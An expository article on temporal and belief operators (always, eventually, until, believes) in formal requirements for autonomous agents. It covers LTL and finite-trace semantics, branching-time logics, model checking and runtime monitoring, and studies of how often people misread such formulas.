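# Temporal and belief operators in requirements for agents: always, eventually and believes

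## Runs, states and requirements on an agent

Temporal logic is the branch of logic that deals with statements whose truth can change over time. Computer scientists use it to write requirements on programs: what must hold at every moment while the program runs, what must happen sooner or later, what must hold until something else happens. If the program is an agent, meaning a program that makes its own decisions about what to do, the people who write its requirements often add an operator for what the agent believes. A requirement on a mobile robot might then be

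□(B obstacle → ◇ stopped)

In English this is roughly "always, if the robot believes there is an obstacle, it eventually stops". The box □ stands for "always", the diamond ◇ for "eventually", B for "believes" and the arrow → for "if … then". In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) checked formulas of this kind against the decision-making programs of rescue robots, satellites and a car's cruise control. They mainly wanted to ensure that such a program never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe.

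### Why an agent has beliefs

Designers had a practical reason to describe programs as having beliefs. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) explain it using OASIS, an air-traffic system then being tested at Sydney airport. OASIS has to calculate when each aircraft will arrive, put the aircraft in a good order and issue instructions to the pilots. The right instruction depends on the wind, but no single measurement gives the wind over the whole area. The system gets readings only from some aircraft, at some times, wherever they happen to be. It therefore needs a component that stores the information it has gathered, and it must update that component after each new reading. Rao and Georgeff call this component the system's beliefs, whether the programmer builds it as a variable, a database or a set of logical expressions. They avoid the word "knowledge" because the stored information can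 be wrong, for instance when a sensor is less accurate than the designer assumed.

Rao and Georgeff add two more components. Desires are the objectives that the system has to meet, and intentions are the course of action that it has currently chosen. Conditions change while the program is still calculating, so it may carry out a plan that no longer makes sense if it never reconsiders its choice, but it may spend its time calculating if it reconsiders at every step. Storing its intentions lets the program carry on with its current choice and reconsider only when something important changes. A program built from beliefs, desires and intentions is a BDI agent.

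Programming languages for BDI agents include AgentSpeak, Jason and Gwendolen. A program in one of them typically contains beliefs, goals and plans, and each plan has a condition under which it applies. In rough outline, one plan in the work of Dennis and colleagues covers a rescue robot that has the goal of leaving its square, believes that it is on that square, has no belief that a human is there, and believes that some other square is still unchecked. The robot then adds the belief that the present square is empty, replaces its belief about its own position with the new square, and moves. Because the program updates the belief about position before the move, the robot briefly "believes" that it is on a square it has not yet reached.

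Dennis and colleagues give two further reasons to keep beliefs explicit. First, after an accident or a near miss, investigators will want to know what information the system had and what it was trying to achieve, and a BDI agent stores both in a readable form. Second, an engineer can try to prove that the agent chose acceptably given its beliefs, and can compare its choice with that of a human operator who had the same sensor readings, without first building an accurate model of the physical world. The result covers the agent's decisions but not their effects outside the agent.

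### States and runs

The standard model of a program in time comes from Pnueli's *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977). A system has a set of states, each a complete description of the system at one moment. One of these is the initial state, and a transition relation fixes which states may follow each state. A run, which other authors call a trace, path or execution, is a sequence of states that begins with the initial state and follows the transition relation at every step. Time is only the position in this sequence, and a step has no fixed duration. Pnueli mentions programs that drive robots as an example, since the model requires only that the system change in separate steps.

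A state often has more than one permitted successor. The obstacle may or may not appear, and the brakes may engage now or a little later. One robot therefore has many possible runs, which cause most of the difficulty in checking it.

The simplest claim about a state is an atomic proposition, which contains no logical operators. For example, "obstacle" and "stopped" are each true in some states and false in others.

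The state of an agent system includes the agent's internal state, so it covers beliefs as well as facts about the environment. Dennis and colleagues used AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), a tool that checks BDI programs. In AJPF, a state consists of the local state of every agent and the state of the environment. "Obstacle" describes the environment, while "B obstacle" describes what the robot believes. Each is true or false in every state, and the definition of a state doesn't require them to have the same truth value.

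Here is a run of a small robot in which they do not always agree. The same run is the example in later sections.

| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4, repeating forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| obstacle | false | **true** | **true** | **true** | false |
| B obstacle | false | false | **true** | **true** | **true** |
| stopped | false | false | false | **true** | **true** |

An obstacle appears at step 1. The robot starts to believe the obstacle is there only at step 2, perhaps because the sensor reading takes a step to arrive. The robot stops at step 3. At step 4 the obstacle has gone, but the robot still believes it is there. Because step 4 repeats forever, the robot never drops this belief and remains stopped for the rest of the run.

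The run's five different states cover every combination of fact and belief: no obstacle and no belief (step 0), an obstacle that the robot misses (step 1), an obstacle that it believes in (steps 2 and 3), and a belief with no obstacle behind it (step 4). The run is infinite, but five columns are enough to show it because the last state repeats. AJPF similarly assumes that a run, even an infinite one, contains only finitely many different states.

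### A requirement is a test of runs

For a program that computes an answer and halts, a requirement can be about the answer. Pnueli pointed out that this leaves out operating systems and everything else that is supposed to keep running. If an operating system halts, something has usually gone wrong, and its users want it to respond properly to each request. A robot is also supposed to keep running, so a requirement on it has to be about the whole run, and each run either passes or fails.

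Take three requirements and the run in the table:

- The robot stops at some step. The run passes, because of step 3.
- The robot is stopped at every step at which there is an obstacle. The run fails, at steps 1 and 2.
- Whenever the robot believes that there is an obstacle, it is stopped then or at some later step. The run passes. The belief holds at steps 2, 3 and 4, and the robot is stopped from step 3 on.

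The third requirement is the formula from the beginning of the section. It applies when the robot believes there is an obstacle, whereas the second applies when there actually is one, and it also allows the robot to stop later. This run passes the third requirement because of the allowed delay. A requirement to be stopped whenever the robot believes there is an obstacle fails at step 2, where the robot has the belief but is still moving, while a requirement to stop eventually after any real obstacle is met. The belief matters a great deal on other runs, for example when the sensor is broken and the robot never forms the belief.

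Pnueli argued that the usual notions of a correct program reduce to two patterns. Invariance means that a property holds in every state the program can reach, and eventuality means that whenever one situation arises, another is guaranteed to follow. He did not think these covered every useful property, and gave fairness between users as a counterexample. If A asks for a resource before B does, B should not get it before A. But a large share of the requirements on agents fit one of the two patterns, with beliefs in place of his requests and program variables.

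### Checking every run and watching one

The table shows one run, but the robot meets a requirement only if all its runs pass, so one passing run proves little. Model checking automatically searches for a run that fails. Leucker (2023) describes the problem as whether all runs of the system satisfy the specification.

It may seem odd that a computer can answer this, since there can be infinitely many runs and each of them is infinitely long. The answer is that the number of *states* is finite, so the computer can search the graph of states instead. Pnueli's paper already contains a procedure for requirements of the form "whenever p, eventually q":

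1. Find every reachable state in which p is true and q is not.
2. Delete every state in which q is true.
3. From each state found in step 1, look for an infinite path through what remains. If there is one, some run reaches p and then never reaches q, so the requirement fails. If there is none, it holds.

For the robot, let p be "B obstacle" and q be "stopped", and suppose first that the robot can only do what the table shows. The state at step 2 is the only one with the belief and without the stop. Deleting the stopped states removes steps 3 and 4. Nothing now leads onward from step 2, so the requirement holds. Next suppose that the brakes can fail to engage, so that the state at step 2 can also follow itself. The path 2, 2, 2, … now survives the deletion, and the run 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, … breaks the requirement. A model checker would return that run to the engineer as a counterexample. (Pnueli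 also ignored runs on which some part of the system waits forever for its turn. Whether an engineer may ignore a brake that never engages is a question about the brake, and logic does not settle it.)

Later procedures handle much richer formulas. *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, by Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, gives a procedure for formulas about branching futures. The procedure's running time is proportional to the size of the formula and to the size of the state graph, but the state graph can be enormous, so checking can still take a long time.

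AJPF searches the agent's program itself, whereas engineers usually search a model of the program, which may differ from it. It builds on Java PathFinder, a modified Java virtual machine that can return to earlier points in an execution and try the other ways it could have continued. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that this is typically much slower than ordinary model checking. To account for the world outside the agent, they first work out from the agent's program what information can reach it, then have the checker try all possible combinations of that information. For the small robot, the sensor may or may not report an obstacle at each step, whether or not there is one. The result then holds whatever the robot perceives, but the checker has to search many more states.

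Monitoring, or runtime verification, uses a program called a monitor to watch one run as it happens and compare it with the requirement. According to *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, this method is lighter than an exhaustive search but covers only the executions that have been observed. The monitor also has to work with an unfinished run. For example, after watching the robot up to step 2, it can already report that the robot was moving while there was an obstacle. It cannot yet report a violation of the requirement that the robot eventually stops, because the robot may still stop at step 3.

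Monitoring is useful even for a system that has passed a model check. As Leucker explains in *Teaching Runtime Verification*, the check is often done on a model, and the real implementation may behave slightly differently. A monitor on the real robot can catch that difference when it occurs.

### Origins and notation

The temporal and belief operators have separate origins. Arthur Prior developed his logic of tenses from the early 1950s to address philosophical questions about determinism, God's foreknowledge and human freedom (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Temporal Logic*, 1999). In 1962 Jaakko Hintikka used possible worlds to interpret "agent c knows" and "agent c believes" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemic Logic*). Pnueli adapted a fragment of tense logic in 1977 to reason about programs, especially those that run in parallel. In 1981 Clarke and Emerson presented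 a logic in which one moment can have several futures, and used it to construct the part of a program that coordinates parallel processes (*Design and synthesis of synchronization skeletons using branching time temporal logic*, 1982). Rao and Georgeff (1991) joined belief to branching time in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*. In earlier work by Cohen and Levesque, each world that an agent considers possible was a single line of events. Rao and Georgeff made each one a tree, so that a formula can also express which options the agent believes to be open.

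With so many origins, the spellings differ.

| Meaning | Symbol used here | Other spellings |
|---|---|---|
| always | □p | G p ("globally") |
| eventually | ◇p | F p |
| p until q, and q does come | p U q | |
| p until q, but q may never come | p W q | U in Rao and Georgeff's 1991 paper |
| agent a believes p | B_a p, or B p if there is only one agent | BEL(p) |
| agent a has the goal p | Goal_a p | GOAL(p); G_a p in AJPF |
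| on all futures from here | A | inevitable |
| on some future from here | E | optional |
| not, and, or | ¬, ∧, ∨ | ~ or !, &, \| |
| if … then | → | ⇒, ⊃ |

The letter G is the easiest to misread. In Pnueli's paper and in many tools, G p means that p holds globally, at every step from now on. In AJPF, G with an agent's name as a subscript means that the agent has p as a goal, which it may never achieve. For that reason, the goal operator appears here as a whole word. The letter A also has two meanings. In branching-time logic it means "on all futures", but in AJPF it marks the last action that an agent took. The meaning of U varies too, as the table shows, because Rao and Georgeff's version does not require that q ever holds. Prior's F and G exclude the present moment, while Pnueli counts the present as part of the future. Nearly all later work on programs follows Pnueli.

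## What "always", "eventually" and "until" say about one run

In Pnueli's convention, the future includes the present, so a light that is on now and never again is "eventually" on. A light that comes on at the next step and then stays on is not "always" on, because it is off now. Linear temporal logic (LTL) formalizes this convention. Its formulas are true or false of one run at a time, so we can ignore the system's other runs for now.

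### Truth at a step

Number the steps of a run 0, 1, 2 and so on. Every formula has a truth value at every step. If the formula contains no temporal operator, its value at step i depends only on the state at step i. Otherwise:

- X p ("next"; some authors write ○p) is true at step i if p is true at step i + 1.
- □p is true at step i if p is true at every step j ≥ i.
- ◇p is true at step i if p is true at some step j ≥ i.
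- p U q is true at step i if q is true at some step j ≥ i, and p is true at every step k with i ≤ k < j.
- p W q is true at step i if p U q is true there or □p is true there.

A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. p and q can be any formulas, including ones that contain temporal operators.

"Always" and "eventually" are duals. □p is false at a step exactly when p is false at that step or a later one, which is when ◇¬p is true. So □p is equivalent to ¬◇¬p, and ◇p to ¬□¬p. An engineer can write "the robot never hits a wall" as □¬hit or as ¬◇hit. "Eventually" is also a special case of "until", because ◇p is equivalent to true U p.

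We can practise on the small robot from the previous section. An obstacle is present at steps 1 to 3. From step 2 on, the robot believes an obstacle is present, and from step 3 on, it is stopped. Step 4 repeats forever.

| Formula | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4, repeating forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X stopped | false | false | **true** | **true** | **true** |
| □ stopped | false | false | false | **true** | **true** |
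| ◇□ stopped | **true** | **true** | **true** | **true** | **true** |
| ◇ obstacle | **true** | **true** | **true** | **true** | false |
| □◇ obstacle | false | false | false | false | false |
| □◇ B obstacle | **true** | **true** | **true** | **true** | **true** |

We evaluate a nested formula from the inside out. In □◇ obstacle, the inner formula ◇ obstacle is true at steps 0 to 3, because the obstacle is present or still to come. It is false at step 4, because the obstacle has gone for good. The box requires ◇ obstacle to be true at every step, so □◇ obstacle is false. If we replace the obstacle with the belief, the formula is true, because the robot never drops the belief.

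"Next" can express short, fixed delays. On this run, □(obstacle → X B obstacle) holds, which means that whenever there is an obstacle, one step later the robot believes there is one. □(B obstacle → X stopped) also holds, so whenever the robot believes there is an obstacle, it is stopped one step later.

The formula ◇p ∧ ◇q does not require p and q to be true at the same step, and they can come true in either order. On this run, the robot is stopped at one step and lacks the belief that there is an obstacle at another, so ◇ stopped ∧ ◇¬B obstacle is true. But ◇(stopped ∧ ¬B obstacle) is false, because the robot has the belief whenever it is stopped.

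### Until, strong and weak

The formula ¬stopped U B obstacle means "the robot keeps moving until it believes there is an obstacle". The robot is moving at steps 0 and 1 and first believes there is an obstacle at step 2, so the formula is true. The robot is still moving at step 2, which is allowed because p U q puts no condition on p from the first step where q is true. English "until" often suggests that the first thing stops when the second begins, and an engineer who means that has to add it, for example by writing p U (q ∧ ¬p).

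The choice between U and W matters when q may never happen. Suppose the engineer wants the robot not to believe in an obstacle before there has been one. On the run in the table, ¬B obstacle U obstacle and ¬B obstacle W obstacle are both true. If no obstacle ever appears and the robot never believes in one, the robot has still met the requirement, but the version with U is false because U requires an obstacle to appear eventually. The version with W is true on this run too, so it is the one the engineer needs. In general, p U q is equivalent to (p W q) ∧ ◇q.

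### Again and again, or for good

□◇p means that at every step, p is true then or at some later step. On an infinite run, this means p is true infinitely often. ◇□p means that from some step on, p is always true. ◇□p implies □◇p, because if p stays true from step 3 on, every step has a later one where p is true.

The converse fails, but the robot's run is too simple to show it. When a run ends in one state that repeats forever, □◇p and ◇□p are both true exactly when p is true in that state, so a counterexample needs a longer loop. Suppose a cleaning robot is at its dock at every even step and away at every odd step. Then □◇ docked is true because the robot keeps coming back to its dock, but ◇□ docked is false because it never stays there.

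Because □ and ◇ are duals, ¬□◇p is equivalent to ◇□¬p. A run therefore fails "again and again p" exactly when it reaches a step after which p never happens. If the robot docks after 10 steps, then after another 100, then after another 1,000, with the gaps growing forever, it still satisfies □◇ docked.

### Safety, liveness and missing deadlines

The small robot has broken □(obstacle → stopped) by step 1, and nothing it does later can change that. In *Defining Liveness* (1985), Alpern and Schneider used this idea to define a safety property as one where every run that breaks the property has a finite beginning whose every continuation also breaks it. A liveness property is one where every finite beginning can be continued into a run that satisfies the property.

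◇ stopped is a liveness property because any finite beginning in which the robot has not stopped can be extended with a state in which it is stopped, and the result satisfies ◇ stopped. This is true however long the beginning is, so no finite observation refutes the formula. The equivalence between ◇p and p ∨ X◇p also shows this. Either the robot is stopped now or ◇ stopped holds at the next step, where the same two options apply, so the robot can put off stopping any finite number of times.

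The definition of liveness covers every sequence of states that can be written down, including those the robot cannot carry out. So ◇ stopped is a liveness property even if a broken brake makes it physically impossible for the robot to stop. A model checker can still refute ◇ stopped for such a robot by finding a loop in which it never stops, as in the counterexample 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, … from the previous section.

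The requirement □(B obstacle → ◇ stopped) is also a liveness property, since any beginning can continue with a robot that stands still forever. It therefore contains no deadline at all. If the engineer wants the robot to stop within two steps of forming the belief, this can go into the formula:

□(B obstacle → (stopped ∨ X stopped ∨ XX stopped))

This requirement is a safety property. If the agent has the belief at one step and doesn't stop at that step or the next two, the run violates the requirement, and no later step can change that. The limit is in steps, so an engineer who wants a limit in seconds needs timed operators.

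Safety properties have the opposite weakness, in that a robot can satisfy many of them by doing nothing. A robot that never moves satisfies □(obstacle → stopped). The robot in the table also meets its requirement, then stands still forever because of a false belief. An engineer can rule this out by adding the liveness property □◇¬stopped, which this run violates.

Some requirements, such as p U q, are neither safety nor liveness properties. If p fails at some step and q has not held by then, the run up to that step is enough to refute p U q. But if p holds forever and q never does, the formula is false even though no finite beginning of the run refutes it. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. For p U q, these are the formulas p W q and ◇q given above.

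### Runs that end

The definitions so far assume infinite runs, but a plan has a last action, and many programs are supposed to finish. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi noted that researchers in planning and in business processes often used LTL formulas for finite runs, with little discussion of how this affected the formulas' meaning. The logic they examined, LTLf, has the same formulas as LTL but different truth conditions. If the last step is number n, "every step j ≥ i" becomes "every step j from i to n", and "some step" changes in the same way. X p is true at step i only if i < n and p is true at step i + 1.

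In LTLf, X p is false at the last step of a run, whatever p is. The formula ¬X true is therefore true only at the last step, so LTLf can use it to refer to the end of the run. De Giacomo and Vardi abbreviate it as Last. On infinite runs ¬X p and X¬p are equivalent, but at the last step of a finite run ¬X p is true and X¬p is false. Many authors therefore add a weak next operator, which is true at the last step whatever p is.

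On a run with steps 0 to n, □◇p and ◇□p are each true exactly when p is true at step n.

- Suppose □◇p is true. Then ◇p is true at every step, including step n. The only step from n to n is n itself, so p is true there.
- Suppose ◇□p is true. Then from some step i on, p is true at every step up to n, so it is true at n.
- Suppose p is true at step n. Then from any step i there is a step with p still to come or present, namely n, so □◇p is true. Also, □p is true at step n because there are no later steps to check, so ◇□p is true.

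If the robot's run is cut off after step 3, □◇ obstacle becomes true, since the obstacle is still there at the end. Recording one more step makes the formula false. It means "again and again" on an infinite run, but on a finite run its truth depends on when the recording stopped.

A requirement copied from a textbook about infinite runs can give misleading results on a finite log. Suppose an engineer uses □◇ docked to require that a cleaning robot return to its dock regularly, and checks it on the log of one shift. A robot that wandered about all shift and reached the dock in the final minute passes, while one that docked every ten minutes fails if the log ends while it is out on the floor. The formula is legal, so every tool will evaluate it without an error message.

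De Giacomo and Vardi conclude that directly nesting the two operators has no useful meaning in LTLf. Nesting them through an implication does. □(low battery → ◇ docked) still means that whenever the battery is low, the robot docks then or later, before the run ends. The condition has to add something, however. □(¬docked → ◇ docked) looks like a repair but is equivalent to □◇ docked, and so it collapses too. (De Giacomo and Vardi also remark that "liveness" is not quite the right word for ◇p on finite runs. Once a finite run is complete, one can simply check whether p occurred.)

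Sometimes the collapsed meaning is the intended one. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) gives a peer-review example in which every reviewer eventually reaches a deadline by which all the submissions they review have their evaluations. The last step of the run serves as the deadline.

Another common approach is to keep the infinite-run definitions and treat the last state as repeating forever. Bauer and Haslum studied this reading for plans in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited* and showed that it obeys all the equivalences of ordinary LTL, so ¬X p and X¬p are equivalent again. However, □◇p still only requires p to hold in the last state, because that state is the one that repeats. This reading can also disagree with LTLf, as it does for □(B obstacle → X stopped) on the robot's run, cut off after step 3. The robot has the belief at step 3, and in LTLf there is no next step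 at which it could be stopped, so the requirement fails. If step 3 repeats, the robot is stopped at the next step and the requirement holds. Two correctly implemented tools could therefore return opposite verdicts on the same log if they use different readings.

Ending the run can also make a requirement much shorter. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, give the example of a philosopher with a bowl of ice cream. If she wants to eat it, she has to do so before it melts. Let the run end when the ice cream melts, and □(wants → ◇ eats) is enough. On an infinite run the author of the formula needs an extra proposition, melted, and four conditions:

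- the ice cream is not melted at the start, and eventually it is: ¬melted ∧ ◇ melted
- once melted, it stays melted: □(melted → □ melted)
- before that, wanting leads to eating in time: □(melted ∨ (wants → ◇(eats ∧ ¬melted)))

De Giacomo and Vardi's general translation from LTLf to LTL uses the same trick, with a proposition that is true up to the end of the finite run and false forever after.

### How often people get the operators wrong

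The definitions fit on half a page, but people who have studied them still make mistakes. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began their research after two of them attended a talk about LTL in robot planning. The speaker's short introduction to LTL contained an error that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, even though some of the audience knew LTL.

They collected answers in four rounds over two years. In round 1, in spring 2020, 90 students from an applied logic course at a private US university wrote questions for one another and answered them, to reveal difficulties that experts would not think of. In round 2, 57 students from the next year's course took a survey built from the most productive of these questions. In round 3, 29 researchers, 22 of whom worked at least partly in formal methods, each answered nine questions drawn at random from the same pool. All 29 had encountered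 LTL before. In round 4, 11 students from a third year of the course took a similar survey over video and explained their reasoning aloud. The questions were about very simple systems: a panel with a red, a green and a blue light, and in round 4 a locomotive with an engine, a door and a headlight.

There were three tasks. In the first, people put a formula into English, as one does when reading a specification. In the second, they put an English sentence into a formula, as one does when writing it. The third, which the researchers added after round 1, showed a formula and a run and asked whether the run satisfied the formula. The shares of wrong answers in the two translation tasks were:

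| | Round 2 (57 students) | Round 3 (29 researchers) | Round 4 (11 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English to formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

These are shares of answers, so one confused person can contribute several errors, and the researchers in round 3 wrote only 58 formulas. Even so, more than a quarter of those formulas were wrong, and the questions involved only three coloured lights.

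The commonest mistake in writing formulas was a missing "always". One question asked for a rule about a blinking red light: each time it is on, it must go off at the next step and come back on one step later. The right answer is

□(red → (X¬red ∧ XX red))

Without the box, the formula applies only at step 0, so any behaviour satisfies it if the light is off then. Likewise, B obstacle → ◇ stopped places no demand on a robot that starts without the belief. Two coders who sorted the wrong answers by type found a missing or added "always" in 47 of the written formulas in round 2, 7 in round 3 and 10 in round 4. Every writing question in every round drew at least one answer that was missing the "always". People also made the reverse mistake, reading red → XXX red as a rule about every step when it applies only at the first.

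The difference between strong until (U) and weak until (W) caused more trouble in reading. People had to translate (red U blue) ∧ □red into English. If U is read as W, the formula means only that the red light is always on. With strong until, the blue light must also come on at some point. In the task with runs, this confusion was the most frequent error in all three rounds, with 29 wrong answers in round 2, 2 in round 3 and 9 in round 4. A smaller group thought that red U green requires the red light to go off when the green one comes on.

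The experts' mistake was about "eventually". To express "the red light is on in exactly one state", several people wrote ◇(red ∧ X□¬red). This formula requires the light to be on at some step and off at every later step, but it allows the light to be on at any number of earlier steps. These people seem to have assumed that ◇ picks out the *first* red step. A correct version uses until: ¬red U (red ∧ X□¬red). Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

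Students in Greenman and colleagues' data sometimes wrote □red U ¬red, presumably to mean "red stays on until it goes off". By the truth condition for U, this formula is equivalent to ¬red, although Greenman and colleagues describe it as unsatisfiable. If the light is off at step 0, the right-hand side is true immediately, so the left-hand side never has to hold.

Part of the problem is vocabulary. The course in round 2 used a tool that writes "next" as "after", and some students wrote "red after not red", as they would in English. The tool treated the space between two terms as "and", so it accepted the formula but gave it a meaning the students didn't intend. The maintainers of Alloy, the modelling language the tool is based on, agreed to stop treating spaces within a line as "and".

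The setting was artificial, since nobody had a real system to specify or a way to test their formulas. Testing would have exposed some errors, but Greenman and colleagues point out that a model checker still reports success if the program and the formula are wrong in the same way. Correct answers may also hide misunderstandings. Someone who writes (p U q) ∧ ◇q has a correct formula, but the redundant ◇q suggests that they think U is weak.

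### The later studies

Greenman, Prasad and colleagues followed this up with five surveys, which collected over 3,000 answers. Three were about the difference between LTL and LTLf. Two of these went to students on a UK course about self-programming agents, and the third went to people at or connected with a research symposium on finite-run logics. The remaining two surveys went to students on a US course in embedded systems, who had learned LTL only from their textbook before the first survey and had also attended a lecture before the second.

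| Wrong answers | UK students 2023 (22) | UK students 2024 (18) | Symposium (24) | US beginners, first survey (31) | US beginners, second survey (24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the run satisfy the formula? | 2% | 3% | 8% | 27% | 20% |
| Formula to English | 16% | 16% | 20% | 48% | 39% |
| English to formula | 21% | 25% | 34% | 66% | 63% |

The columns can't be compared fairly, because the surveys had different questions and the people at the symposium had only 15 minutes for a first attempt. The results therefore don't show that specialists know less than students. But the order of difficulty is the same in every column, with writing formulas the hardest.

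People also made errors specific to finite runs, mostly about length. When asked to describe red ∧ ¬X blue, they answered that the first state is red and the second is not blue. In LTLf, a run of a single red step also satisfies the formula, since X blue is false when there is no next step. Seven answers missed that the blinking-light formula from the earlier study never lets the light come on in a finite run, because it requires every red step to be followed by another red step two steps later.

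Another question asked for an infinite-run formula for "green is on in the final state". The correct answer is that none exists, because an infinite run has no final state. Six answers gave ◇□green, which is correct in LTLf by the collapse proved above but means something different in LTL. The slides for the same study (Greenman and colleagues, 2024) include a simpler error about ordinary LTL, in which someone said a run did not satisfy ◇red ∧ ◇green because green came before red.

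In both studies, every infinite run in the run-matching questions ended by repeating one state forever. The □◇ and ◇□ formulas have the same truth value on such runs, so these questions could not show whether people confuse the two on infinite runs.

Someone who can read a formula correctly may still not see whether it is the right requirement. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this with signal temporal logic, which applies "always" and "eventually" to measured quantities over stated time intervals. The 62 participants came from the general public and from formal methods research groups. Each participant saw 30 small maps of a capture-the-flag game, each with a formula that limited what the blue team could do. They had to decide whether *every* plan that met the formula would win and, if not, whether this was because no plan could meet it or because some plan that met it could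 lose. The formulas appeared as symbols, indented English or decision trees. Participants earned money for each correct answer.

Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points, compared with about 33% for random guessing among three options. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but the correlation was weak (0.28). Participants preferred the English version, but the format made no significant difference, which is evidence against the idea that the symbols are the main obstacle.

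Participants also tended to approve the formulas that a safety check should catch. Most of their answers were correct when a formula guaranteed a win, but most were wrong when it allowed a loss. They were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, and the 13 people familiar with formal methods showed no significant difference in confidence. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the run-matching answers from the 2022 study and found a similar pattern, with participants finding it harder to spot that a run breaks a formula than that it satisfies one.

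They do not treat 45% as an estimate for real engineering, because the game was new to everyone and formal methods researchers rarely check formulas by hand. They were testing a claim, found in 25 papers on temporal logic, that such formulas are easy for humans to interpret. None of those papers had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors. They suggest that the error rate on losing formulas may have been high because participants looked for one winning plan and stopped there, when the question was about all the plans.

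## All futures or some future: the branching operators

An LTL formula is true or false of a single run, and engineers require it to be true of every run. That requirement is not part of the formula, so it cannot be weakened to "some run" within LTL. Engineers often want the formula to hold on every run, but some requirements concern possible futures that may never happen. For example, the owner of a robot with an off switch requires that it stay possible to switch the robot off, even if nobody ever does.

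### A and E

Branching-time logic moves the choice between "every run" and "some run" into the formula. From a given state, the transition relation allows one or more continuations, which we can call the runs from that state. If φ is a formula about one run, then:

- A φ is true at a state if φ is true of every run from that state.
- E φ is true at a state if φ is true of at least one run from that state.

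The two are duals, like □ and ◇, so A φ is equivalent to ¬E¬φ.

In CTL (computation tree logic), the branching logic of Clarke and Emerson, every temporal operator must come directly after its own A or E. Emerson and Halpern (1986), in *"Sometimes" and "Not Never" Revisited*, define a larger logic, CTL*, without this restriction. A CTL* formula can put A or E in front of any LTL formula and use the result as part of further formulas. A(◇□p) is therefore a CTL* formula but not a CTL formula.

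Authors usually write the CTL pairs in letters, with G ("globally") for □ and F for ◇.

| Formula | Meaning | Example on a robot |
|---|---|---|
| AG p | p holds at every step of every future | AG ¬collision: the robot never collides |
| AF p | every future reaches p | AF docked: whatever happens, the robot docks sooner or later |
| EF p | some future reaches p | EF docked: the robot may still dock |
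| EG p | p holds at every step of some future | EG ¬docked: the robot may stay away from its dock forever |
| AG EF p | from every reachable state, some future reaches p | AG EF off: from every state, a safe shutdown remains possible |

The small robot with unreliable brakes may stay forever in the state of step 2, where it believes there is an obstacle and is still moving. In that state AF stopped is false and EF stopped is true. The robot therefore breaks AG(B obstacle → AF stopped) but meets AG(B obstacle → EF stopped). The second requirement is very weak, since one possible future in which the robot stops is enough.

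The version with AF is equivalent to requiring that the LTL formula □(B obstacle → ◇ stopped) hold on every run. Lamport (1980) noted in *"Sometime" is Sometimes "Not Never"* that the linear and branching versions agree for the two most common patterns, "p always holds" and "whenever p, eventually q". An engineer who needs only these patterns can use either logic.

### The off switch that LTL cannot require

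AG EF off has no equivalent in LTL. The proof uses a robot with two states, on and off. From on, the robot can stay on or move to off, and once off it stays off. AG EF off is true at on, because off is one transition away. If the wire to the switch is cut, the transition from on to off disappears. The only run left from on is on, on, on, …, and AG EF off is now false at on. An LTL formula holds at a state when it is true of every run from that state, and the remaining run was already possible before the cut, so any LTL formula that held at on before the cut still holds there afterwards.

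Suppose some LTL formula φ were equivalent to AG EF off. The first robot satisfies AG EF off, so all its runs from the state on satisfy φ. The second robot, whose wire is cut, has only one run from on. That run is also a run of the first robot, so it satisfies φ. The second robot would then satisfy φ but violate AG EF off, which contradicts the equivalence.

Removing options from a system can break AG EF p, but it never breaks an LTL requirement that the system already met. An engineer can try to work around this in LTL by adding a proposition, "switch works", and requiring □ switch works. But then something outside the logic has to guarantee that "switch works" is true only in states from which the robot can reach off.

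The argument from deleted runs comes from Lamport. His own example used a set of runs that no transition relation can produce. In it, a program in state q could move to p at once or stay in q forever, but it couldn't stay for one step and then move, even though it would still be in q. Emerson and Halpern objected that the future of a real program depends only on its present state. They repaired the proof by applying a two-state model, like the one above, to EF p.

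### The lasting state that CTL cannot require

CTL has a gap of its own. Suppose every run of a delivery robot should satisfy ◇□ in_service, so that from some step on the robot is always in service. The robot has three states:

1. It is in service with its old software. It can remain in this state forever or go on to state 2.
2. It is out of service for an update, and state 3 follows.
3. It is in service with its new software, and it stays there forever.

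Every run meets the requirement. One run stays in state 1 forever, so the robot is always in service. All the others pass through state 2 once and end in state 3.

The robot does not satisfy AF AG in_service, the obvious CTL translation of ◇□ in_service. AG in_service is false at state 1 because an update may come next, so a run that stays in state 1 forever never reaches a state where AG in_service is true. AF AG p requires every run to reach a state after which p holds on all possible continuations, while ◇□p requires only that p eventually stays true on the run that actually happens.

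This example rules out only one translation, but Emerson and Halpern proved that no CTL formula expresses A(◇□p). They worked with E(□◇p), "on some run, p is true infinitely often". The negation of A(◇□p) is E(□◇¬p), and CTL allows negation, so a CTL formula for either requirement would yield one for the other. For every number i they built two models. In the first, some run returns to p infinitely often, and in the second, p can come true at most i times, so E(□◇p) is true at the start of the first model and false at the start of the second. They showed by induction that every CTL formula of length i or less has the same truth value at both starting states. A CTL formula of length i therefore gives the wrong answer for one of the two models built for i.

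Each logic can therefore express something that the other cannot. CTL* includes both, since AG EF p and A(◇□p) are both among its formulas.

### "Sometime" and "not never"

The dispute over which logic to use started with a confusion about words. Around 1978, Susan Owicki organised a seminar at Stanford on Pnueli's new logic. Lamport, who attended, recalls in his later note on *‘Sometime’ is Sometimes ‘Not Never’* that people got very confused by "always" and "eventually". In Pnueli's logic, if something is not always true, it is eventually false. Most computer scientists seemed to Lamport to be thinking in branching time, where this doesn't follow.

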